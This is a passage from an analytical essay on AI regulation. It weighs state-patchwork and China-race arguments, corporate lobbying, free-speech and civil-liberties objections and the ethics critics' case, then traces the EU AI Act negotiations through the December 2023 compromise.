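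The number of laws gives the argument some support. By 1 July 2026, more than half the states had together enacted more than 100 new AI laws in their current sessions (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). CCIA's own survey, announced in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones 2026), found interest in both parties. But the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found that only 12 per cent of the AI bills that states considered in 2025 became law, and that 81 per cent of the new laws put no duties on private AI companies. Only 26 regulated such companies directly.

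Chatbot laws give small companies the most reason to worry. Legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and at least a dozen became law, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, which lobbies for start-ups. Engine also says their requirements have grown more aggressive. But these laws mostly concern consumer protection, so the best evidence of a patchwork of state laws comes from outside safety-motivated regulation.

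Only three states have laws on frontier models, so the patchwork there is small. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while milder ones that followed industry practice passed. New York's law originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, but the final version uses SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue (Mintz, 2026). A start-up with ten employees falls far below that. The state laws still differ in some ways, such as their deadlines for reporting incidents. A company can meet every deadline by keeping to the shortest, but it has to file with each state, and more states could adopt terms that are harder to reconcile.

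State laws on data breaches are a useful precedent. All fifty states require companies to tell customers about stolen data, but the laws differ on deadlines and on what counts as personal information. Companies complain about the cost, and law firms sell charts comparing the rules, but the laws have not made online business unworkable. Congress has debated a single national standard for about two decades without passing one. The precedent suggests that differing state laws are a nuisance rather than a barrier, and that they can last a long time if states act first.

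Most supporters of the state laws would prefer a federal one. Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". The dispute is over whether federal law should be a floor that states may build on or a ceiling they may not exceed. CCIA wants a single rulebook, but its side had lost in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Congress was considering a floor. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, debated preemption with Utah legislator Doug Fiefia and privacy advocate Alan Butler in December 2026, Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

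### The lead over China

The other argument is that safety laws would help China. Andreessen Horowitz's website claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development", and the American Innovators Network says the same of state laws in general. In full, the argument has four steps:

1. Whoever has the most capable AI gains a large economic and military advantage.
2. Safety laws slow down the developers who must obey them.
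3. American laws do not bind Chinese developers, and Beijing will not slow them down to match.
4. Such laws could therefore leave the most powerful systems with a government that cares less about safety and freedom.

The fourth step makes the argument persuasive, because it would apply even to someone who cared only about preventing a catastrophe. A comfortable lead also gives a country time to pause and fix a dangerous model, which it would not have in a close race.

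How much the laws slow developers down depends on what they require. If the American lead was six to nine months, as Sacks estimated in June 2026, a licensing review that delayed every model by three months would use up between a third and half of it. That loss would not grow with each model, and a company could still use its newest model for research during the review. Writing a safety plan and reporting incidents takes much less time, because companies can do most of the work alongside their existing testing. The China argument is therefore fairly strong against licences and weak against laws like SB 53, which American developers had already obeyed for five months when Sacks made his estimate. Opponents reply that reporting duties may lead to licensing later, which nobody can rule out.

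The third step also needs qualifying, because China does regulate AI. Since August 2023, companies there have had to register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch. These rules mainly target political content rather than catastrophic risks, so they are not evidence that China would adopt similar safety duties. But Chinese companies now publish the most widely used open-weight models, which shows that developers can face government checks before release and still compete.

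Other policies probably matter more to the race with China. Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, which AI companies disagree about. In the third quarter of 2025 Anthropic, which supports strict controls, lobbied on them and on a bill that would give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, lobbied for export control reform, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Theft of model weights is another risk, and SB 53 requires developers to explain how they protect them, which could help preserve the American lead.

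Europe has no lead over China to protect, so DigitalEurope warned instead that the EU "risks falling further behind" America and China, and Mistral made a similar case. Europe was already behind when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so the Act did not cause the gap, though investors may have held back in anticipation. There is some evidence that European rules can deter investment. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in young European technology companies fell relative to America's after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. But that law covers almost every business that handles personal data, while the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on a handful of developers.

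### What companies ask for and what they oppose

Technology companies often call for regulation in general but oppose specific bills. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to require licences for powerful AI models. A month later *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's strict high-risk category. Chamber of Progress, a trade association, publicized the leading companies' promise to test their systems before release, but two years later it urged New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act, which would have made safety testing compulsory. After the governor signed a narrower version, the American Innovators Network, which had campaigned against the bill for months, said in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that it shared the law's intent.

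A company can, without hypocrisy, want one federal law and reject several state ones, or favour testing and reject liability. A better test of its sincerity is whether it has ever endorsed a binding bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while the trade groups Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association were lobbying against it. OpenAI opposed earlier state bills but endorsed Illinois's in 2026, even though it was the only one of the three to require outside audits. According to Engine, OpenAI described the result as "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. Those who make the patchwork argument treat that outcome as a problem.

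The companies' own filings suggest that not quite all of the money opposes regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the pro-regulation Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its subjects included AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its $1.97 million for the second quarter was a company record but only a third of what Meta spent.

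## Civil-liberties groups and AI-ethics critics

Companies object mainly to cost, delay and conflicting rules. Civil-liberties groups and AI-ethics scholars do not sell frontier models, and many of them distrust companies and the state equally. Civil libertarians worry about the power a safety law would give officials over software, speech and private records. The ethics scholars mostly want more AI regulation, but they think fear of human extinction has led legislators to focus on the wrong problem.

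### Vague duties and customer records

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had criticized OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, took an early position on California's SB 1047. Its letter to the chair of the state Senate's judiciary committee, *S.B. 1047* (2024), was marked "support if amended", which was closer to opposition than it sounds. EFF liked the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would let people outside the big companies work on large models, and asked the legislature to concentrate on that part.

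EFF's main complaint was that the bill was vague. The March 2024 version counted a model's "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as a safety incident but defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". It also required developers to vouch that a model had none of the listed hazardous abilities, nor any others "of comparable severity", without specifying who would judge what was comparable. EFF expected that only very wealthy companies would be able to work out how to comply.

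It also objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety predictions turned out wrong. Chamber of Progress made the same objection in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, noting that developers would certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison. Both probably overstated the danger. Perjury generally requires a person to swear to something they don't believe, so an honest mistake would be hard to prosecute.

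EFF made a stronger argument about misuse, using an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is usually an ordinary message about a deadline, and the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. The example applies less well to biological weapons, where the model's answer itself can be dangerous.

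The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to keep records on some customers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June version, these companies would have to record a customer's identity and business purpose, and the internet address and time of each visit. They would keep the records for seven years and give them to the attorney general or a new state agency on request. EFF warned that the bill left unclear when officials could demand the records or order a model shut down, and that this could allow the government to control lawful uses.

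These rules would have directly affected few people because they applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a frontier model. The June version also narrowed the definition of a safety incident and allowed court-ordered shutdowns only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It still did not specify what officials had to show before requesting customer records.

For ordinary users, liability probably matters more than record-keeping. A company that is liable for what its customers do with a model has a strong reason to read their conversations. AI companies already scan for abuse, but the threat of lawsuits would make it harder for them to offer a service that keeps no records. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no company has a record of the conversations, which is one reason civil libertarians often side with open-source developers.

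### Whether code and chatbot answers are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting speech, with narrow exceptions. Lawyers who apply it to AI usually begin with *Bernstein v. United States*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and told him to get a licence. Bernstein sued with EFF's help, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that people get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely accept. An appeals panel agreed in 1999.

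*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is a weaker precedent than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The appeals panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and it declined to say whether the same was true of compiled code, which normally only machines read. Model weights are more like compiled code, since nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before it could do so. In 2001 a different appeals court accepted in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did.

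Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers is a separate question, because no person wrote them. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a group best known for defending students and professors, argues that the amendment covers exchanges between chatbots and users because the developer and the user have rights, even though the machine does not. In FIRE's view, the developer makes expressive choices in designing the chatbot, and the user chooses words to seek information. In testimony to Kentucky legislators for the group, Coleman (2026) added that the Constitution protects the right to receive information, to speak anonymously and to refuse to say what the government wants said. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, a summary of a paper by a Washington think tank, describes states as having little room to regulate.

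Courts have not gone that far. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that would still hold if the company left the choice to an AI system. The mother of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot sued its maker, Character Technologies. In May 2025, the federal judge in Florida hearing the case declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were speech, although the company could still invoke its users' right to receive them.

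In the best-known recent case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over its AI Act, a discrimination law covering systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans. xAI argued that the law pressed developers to alter their systems to reflect the state's moral views, according to R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America’s real advantage over China*. Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked the law three days after that, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Because the state had already stopped defending the law in practice, the order is weak evidence of how a judge would rule on a contested safety law.

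### The reply that safety laws regulate conduct

Supporters of safety laws answer that testing a model, guarding its weights and reporting a theft are conduct rather than speech. Law professors quoted in *AI's Future Hangs in the Balance With California Law* pointed out that a model does not exactly express a point of view, since it produces many different statements. A state can require a drug company to run trials even though the company publishes the results in words.

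The ACLU, the largest American civil-liberties organization, has relied on similar reasoning. In 2020 it used an Illinois privacy law to sue Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet for facial recognition. Clearview claimed a First Amendment right to analyse public photographs. The ACLU replied that the law restricted taking a person's faceprint without consent, regardless of what Clearview wanted to express with it. A state judge let the case proceed in 2021, and Clearview settled the next year.

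How well the reply works depends on the duty:

- A licence to publish model weights is the most vulnerable, because it resembles the rule that Bernstein defeated.
- Liability for what a model tells its users is also open to attack, since a court might treat it as punishment for sharing information. SB 1047, like SB 53 after it, tried to reduce that risk by excluding information already available to the public.
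- Compulsory reports are harder to call. NetChoice's *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) claimed that the RAISE Act "compels speech". The Supreme Court has let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, as food companies do on labels. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. Test results look like plain facts, while a company's view of which risks are acceptable looks more like an opinion.
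- Rules on protecting weights or reporting a break-in are the safest, since companies already follow similar rules for customer data.

Besides raising constitutional objections, FIRE suggests, like the free-market institutes, that existing law may be enough to deal with AI. It has criticized many state bills, but its main examples concern deepfakes, elections and discrimination rather than safety. For example, it objected to the costs that an early version of a Texas bill would have placed directly on developers by making them liable for systems that might discriminate. A successful challenge to a law of this kind could still weaken safety laws, because both often require disclosure.

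### The ethics critics' case

On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues responded to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). To support its case, the letter had cited their 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which described language models as systems that string together likely words without understanding them.

Gebru and colleagues listed three harms the letter had left out: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products, synthetic media spreading discrimination and polluting sources of information, and power concentrating in a few hands. They thought talk of "powerful digital minds" made matters worse by encouraging people to trust the products and to blame the machine for what its makers had done. They wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their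 builders". Another of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The critics wanted companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and the design of their models, and be accountable for what their products produce. They also wanted the people affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists and workers traumatized by filtering violent or abusive output. They agreed with parts of the pause letter, including its proposal to watermark synthetic media.

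Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave a broader version of this case in a 2024 paper on what they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that expect technology to transform humanity. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and supplied the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at nearly everything. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, old prejudices survive in work on AGI, and companies use the language of safety to avoid being held responsible. Gebru and Torres include the accelerationists in the bundle, and Torres thinks that they and the effective altruists want almost the same future and differ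 mainly over how to get there.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against the conditions it was built for. A system meant to do everything has no such conditions, so nobody can test it properly. In the paper's abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they conclude that undefined systems like AGI cannot be "appropriately tested for safety". They would prefer developers to build systems with a defined purpose, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper.

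Supporters of safety laws can reply that a developer can test whether a model helps with making a biological weapon without testing everything else it does. But such a test can reveal a dangerous ability more easily than it can prove that none exists. If Gebru and Torres are right, laws like SB 53 are too weak, because they let companies build general systems and require only tests and reports.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan criticizes the historical part. Brennan accepts that people in Silicon Valley often share assumptions that outsiders find strange, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. But Marc Andreessen rejects any slowdown in AI, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite halt, and Torres and Gebru place both men in the bundle. Brennan also points out that most people already care about future generations when they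 worry about climate change. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, because whether people give AI priority depends on whether they expect it to threaten humanity within thirty years. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

Brennan's criticism seems right about the history. An idea can have ugly origins and still be true, and a label that covers both supporters and opponents of these laws cannot show which side is correct. The doubts about AGI do not depend on the label. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* that such a contested goal makes it harder for researchers to choose good ones. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, points to an agreement between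 OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI by $100 billion in profits.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harm

The ethics critics' best-known claim is that fear of extinction takes attention away from harm that AI already does. EFF made the same claim in its letter on SB 1047, and in June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop discussing a future "AI doomsday". The claim could be about what worries the public or about what governments and funders work on. Researchers have mostly tested the first version.

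*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

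Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, which they rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. In the first experiment, the extinction stories also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, though this effect was weaker in the third. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants.

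These experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, but they measured answers given just after people read a few headlines, so they cannot rule out an effect from years of coverage. Fear of extinction also seems to move the public very little. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 people, found that warnings about jobs and children were most effective at mobilizing them and that warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

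Evidence about governments is thinner and points both ways. Before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained that the British government had planned it around the frontier companies' concerns and left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. American states, however, have passed far more laws on other uses of AI than on frontier models. In the autumn of 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes. Legislators clearly had time for both present harms and extinction risk, though they might have done even more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

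The claim also assumes that extinction talk caused what the critics dislike. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies one premise of the claim as the idea that such talk increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then alarmed people. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the effects on institutions, funding and regulation remain an open question.

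### Positions on the bills

The civil-liberties and ethics groups were mostly marginal to the fight over frontier laws. The Assembly committee's June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 lists each organization that had registered a position:

- EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local anti-surveillance group, would support the bill if the legislature amended it.
- The ACLU, FIRE, the AI Now Institute and DAIR are not on the list. They had not registered a position by then, though their members may have had opinions.
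- Every registered opponent was a business or trade group, or a body that speaks for business. A large union, the Californian branch of the Service Employees International Union, supported the bill.

A year later, the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 similarly listed only business groups as opponents and described a broad coalition of civil-society groups, unions and AI safety organizations in favour. EFF has mixed views on state AI laws. It called Colorado's law on automated decisions "far from perfect" but useful, because it let people see how companies used AI to make important decisions about them.

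These groups split most clearly from industry in May 2025, when a House committee advanced a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. EFF strongly opposed the ban, arguing that Congress reacts to new technology far more slowly than the states, so the ban would favour AI companies. The ACLU also opposed it, as did the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which had defended open models alongside Mozilla the year before. CDT warned that without a comprehensive federal law, the ban would leave millions of people unprotected.

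The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) opposed a Senate compromise that June, which would have spared state laws on matters such as child abuse images and artists' voices only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC (2025) objected that laws which protect people from AI nearly always burden it in some way. When supporters of preemption tried to put it into a defence spending bill later that year, EFF said it would benefit "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules". In *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, the AI Now Institute also urged legislators to resist that attempt and to reject bills that would give AI companies immunity from lawsuits.

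In June 2026 more than 130 groups asked Congress to reject a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Common Dreams' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). One opponent of the freeze quoted in the article said state legislators had deliberately written the few regulatory laws they passed to match one another.

Free-speech arguments can be made against federal preemption as well as against state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed to treat some state AI laws as preempted if they coerced companies into altering what their models produce. Miller and Whitford reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (2026) that even some supporters of preemption worried about the proposal's effect on free speech.

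## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

Technology companies and open-source developers first fought a binding AI law in Europe, because the EU began writing its law more than two years before any American legislature considered a bill on frontier models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text. After each settled its own position, their negotiators met the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues.

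### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal regulated AI systems according to their purpose. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put heavy duties on uses it called high-risk, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Most other systems would face light duties or none. This was close to what Jeremy Howard later asked for in "Regulate usage, not development". But a model like GPT-3 has no single purpose, so the duties would fall on the company that turned it into a hiring tool and hardly at all on the company that trained it.

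Slovenia chaired the Council in late 2021 and drafted its compromise texts. It proposed stating explicitly that general-purpose systems remained outside the Act unless someone combined them with a high-risk application, according to *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) by Open Future, a European think tank that promotes open technology.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. In May it proposed that companies should carry some of the high-risk duties if they offered general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The Council of the EU (2022) circulated a definition of general-purpose systems that expressly covered those released as open-source software.

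Alex Engler of Brookings made the best-known objection that August. Engler thought volunteers who published a free model could face rules on risk management, data and documentation, and perhaps lawsuits, because of how strangers used it. In Engler's view, many would then stop publishing and leave the field to the largest companies. Engler wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a high-risk use, since only they would know the use and could test for it.

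Most of those who replied also distrusted the big companies. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and about fifty other signatories urged legislators not to exempt general-purpose models. They argued that a company that buys access to a model cannot examine or repair the data and design choices that cause its faults. Two weeks earlier, Gebru had dismissed the pause letter's warnings about powerful digital minds. Scholars who considered extinction a distraction were now asking for binding rules on the same models that worried the pause letter's signatories.

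EU governments agreed on the Council's position on the Act in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They left the Commission to decide later, through secondary legislation, what makers of general-purpose systems would have to do, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*.

### Parliament turns to the models

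In June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reported. The main new element was a set of duties for "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) explains that these are models "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many tasks.

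Parliament's version would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, and register each model in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to add safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). Parliament set no size limit. It exempted many open-source components but not open-source foundation models.

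Few of these duties were aimed mainly at preventing catastrophe. Parliament based its list as much on worries about bias, copyright and democracy as on fear of weapons or loss of control, so the first big fight over rules for frontier models was only partly about safety. Sam Altman had already told reporters in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took the remark back within days.

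On 30 June, executives of about 150 European companies, including Renault, Heineken, Airbus and Siemens, published an open letter claiming that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". They expected compliance costs and the risk of liability to drive developers and investors abroad. They asked legislators to state broad principles and let an expert body work out the details as the technology changed.

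Most of the signatories' companies used AI models rather than building them, so they had an interest in a European supply. The organizers had a more direct interest. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), they were René Obermann, who chaired Airbus's board; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture fund La Famiglia had invested in the new French developer Mistral; and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become Mistral's main lobbyist.

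Open-source developers published their own paper in July. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, wrote it with Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future. They wanted legislators to make clear that publishing a component in a public repository does not by itself make someone a regulated provider, to let researchers run limited tests in real conditions, and to fit the duties on foundation models to how developers build and release them. They did not ask for a blanket exemption. They also had a fair complaint that some duties were out of proportion for small developers. Parliament would have made developers keep a model's documentation available for ten years, which is routine for Google but a serious commitment for a volunteer group like EleutherAI, which had only just become a legal organization.

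### The crisis of November 2023

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to find a text that both Parliament and the governments would accept. In October it proposed sorting models into three tiers. All foundation models would carry transparency duties, "very capable" ones would carry more, and a third tier would cover general-purpose systems used "at scale", according to *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The European AI Forum, an association, issued the paper with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies.

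In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google urged negotiators to drop the third tier, the one most likely to cover a company with a huge user base. Google also thought that nobody had clearly defined the tiers, and that thresholds might be poor measures of risk in such a young field. The criticism of thresholds has held up fairly well, since compute has become a weaker guide to capability. Researchers, think tanks and campaign groups supported the Spanish plan in a joint letter, according to Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*.

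At a Council working group on 9 November 2023, the three largest member states, Germany, France and Italy, objected to any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the talks two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act at risk*, 2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German legislator Axel Voss, recalled leaving the room and putting the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" (IAPP, *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

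On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that under the proposal developers would follow a code of conduct and publish a data sheet on each model, with its technical details, intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no penalties at first, and later there would be penalties only for repeated breaches.

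The governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself", and that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral. Three days earlier, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said that leaving the models out of the text and handing them to a future AI body might break the deadlock, but that Parliament did not want this. By 1 December, according to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (2023), Parliament still insisted on requirements, the Commission and the Spanish presidency were proposing two tiers, and the Council remained divided.

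### Mistral, Cédric O and Aleph Alpha

Corporate Europe Observatory thinks two start-ups "tipped the scales", and much of its evidence is about access to policymakers. Mistral was little more than two months old and had at most 22 employees when its representatives met Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital policy official. President Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and heard the head of state announce a policy based on it the next.

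O had served in Macron's government until May 2022. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues or owning shares in technology companies, and his Mistral shares had reportedly made him €23 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. He also sat with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, on the committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

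In Germany, Aleph Alpha met with ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at the cabinet's August retreat. Lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained show that the company asked for rules on applications but not on models, which became the German position.

This is good evidence that policymakers listened to the companies, and France's reversal makes it stronger. In May 2022, while O was still a minister, France proposed bringing general-purpose systems under the Act, and O told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". Eighteen months later, France wanted binding rules on the models removed. The most obvious change in between was that France now had a promising developer of its own.

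But the idea of regulating uses of AI rather than models was older than Mistral. The Commission had designed the Act around uses, and Slovenia had proposed leaving out general-purpose systems 17 months before Mistral existed. France and Germany also wanted Europe to have AI companies that could compete with American ones. They could have held this view without being lobbied, though Mistral and Aleph Alpha tied it to particular companies, a deadline and a potential loss.

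In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two had been planning it during the negotiations, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The suspicion rests mainly on the timing and on accounts from people involved in the Act that the American companies had lobbied less towards the end.

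Opponents of the joint paper made an economic case against it. In a statement of 9 December, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) called model developers the "least-cost avoider", the legal term for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. One repair in the model spares a thousand companies from each repairing the same error in their own products. Hacker cited a study from The Future Society, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, which estimated compliance costs at roughly 1 per cent of development costs for models trained with about 10^24 operations. The estimate is of little use for judging the burden on a company with 22 employees, which may be shorter of engineers' time than of money. In Germany, AI experts warned their government that an Act without rules on foundation models would go down as a historic failure.

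### The December compromise

The Spanish presidency put a new draft to national ambassadors on 28 November, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It replaced the three tiers with two. All general-purpose models would have basic duties, and those with "systemic risk" would have more. A model would fall into the stricter group if its training took more than 10^26 operations or it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The presidency also asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk.

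The final trilogue began on 6 December and took about 36 hours over three days. By 7 December, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), negotiators had provisionally settled on 10^25 operations, a tenth of the presidency's figure, and made the number of business users one of several criteria the Commission's new AI Office could consider. They also exempted open-source models from most of the duties. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) described the result as a mixture of the Council's and Parliament's positions.

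| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Adopted law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of all foundation models | Nobody | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk (above 10^25 operations) or designated by the Commission |
| Reducing risks | Health, safety, rights, environment, democracy | Left to a code of conduct | Systemic risks only |
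| Testing | All models, with independent experts | Publish results of bias studies | Models with systemic risk, including simulated attacks |
| Information | Documentation, EU registration, summary of copyrighted training data | Public data sheet | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| Open-source models | Same duties | Same code of conduct | No documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk |
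| Penalties | Fines | Only after repeated breaches | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The three governments lost on the central question, because the law binds developers and lets the Commission fine them, but they won a narrower scope. Parliament would have made every developer reduce risks and bring in outside experts, and even the Spanish draft of 28 November would have required every developer to evaluate its models. The adopted law requires testing and risk reduction only for the few models above the threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that only GPT-4 qualified at the time, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 that did.

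This deal was better for supporters of safety rules than for people worried about bias or discrimination, because the duties that survived apply to the models most likely to be dangerous. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis was also satisfied. Their comments are consistent with successful lobbying, but also with the Act having put its heaviest duties on larger rivals.

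Germany and France could still have blocked the deal. Germany accepted it on 30 January 2024, after the Free Democrats, a liberal party in the governing coalition, dropped their objections. France followed once it had secured regular updates to the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in the passage on copyright, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. Parliament approved the Act in March and the Council in May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect a year later.

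### The Code of Practice

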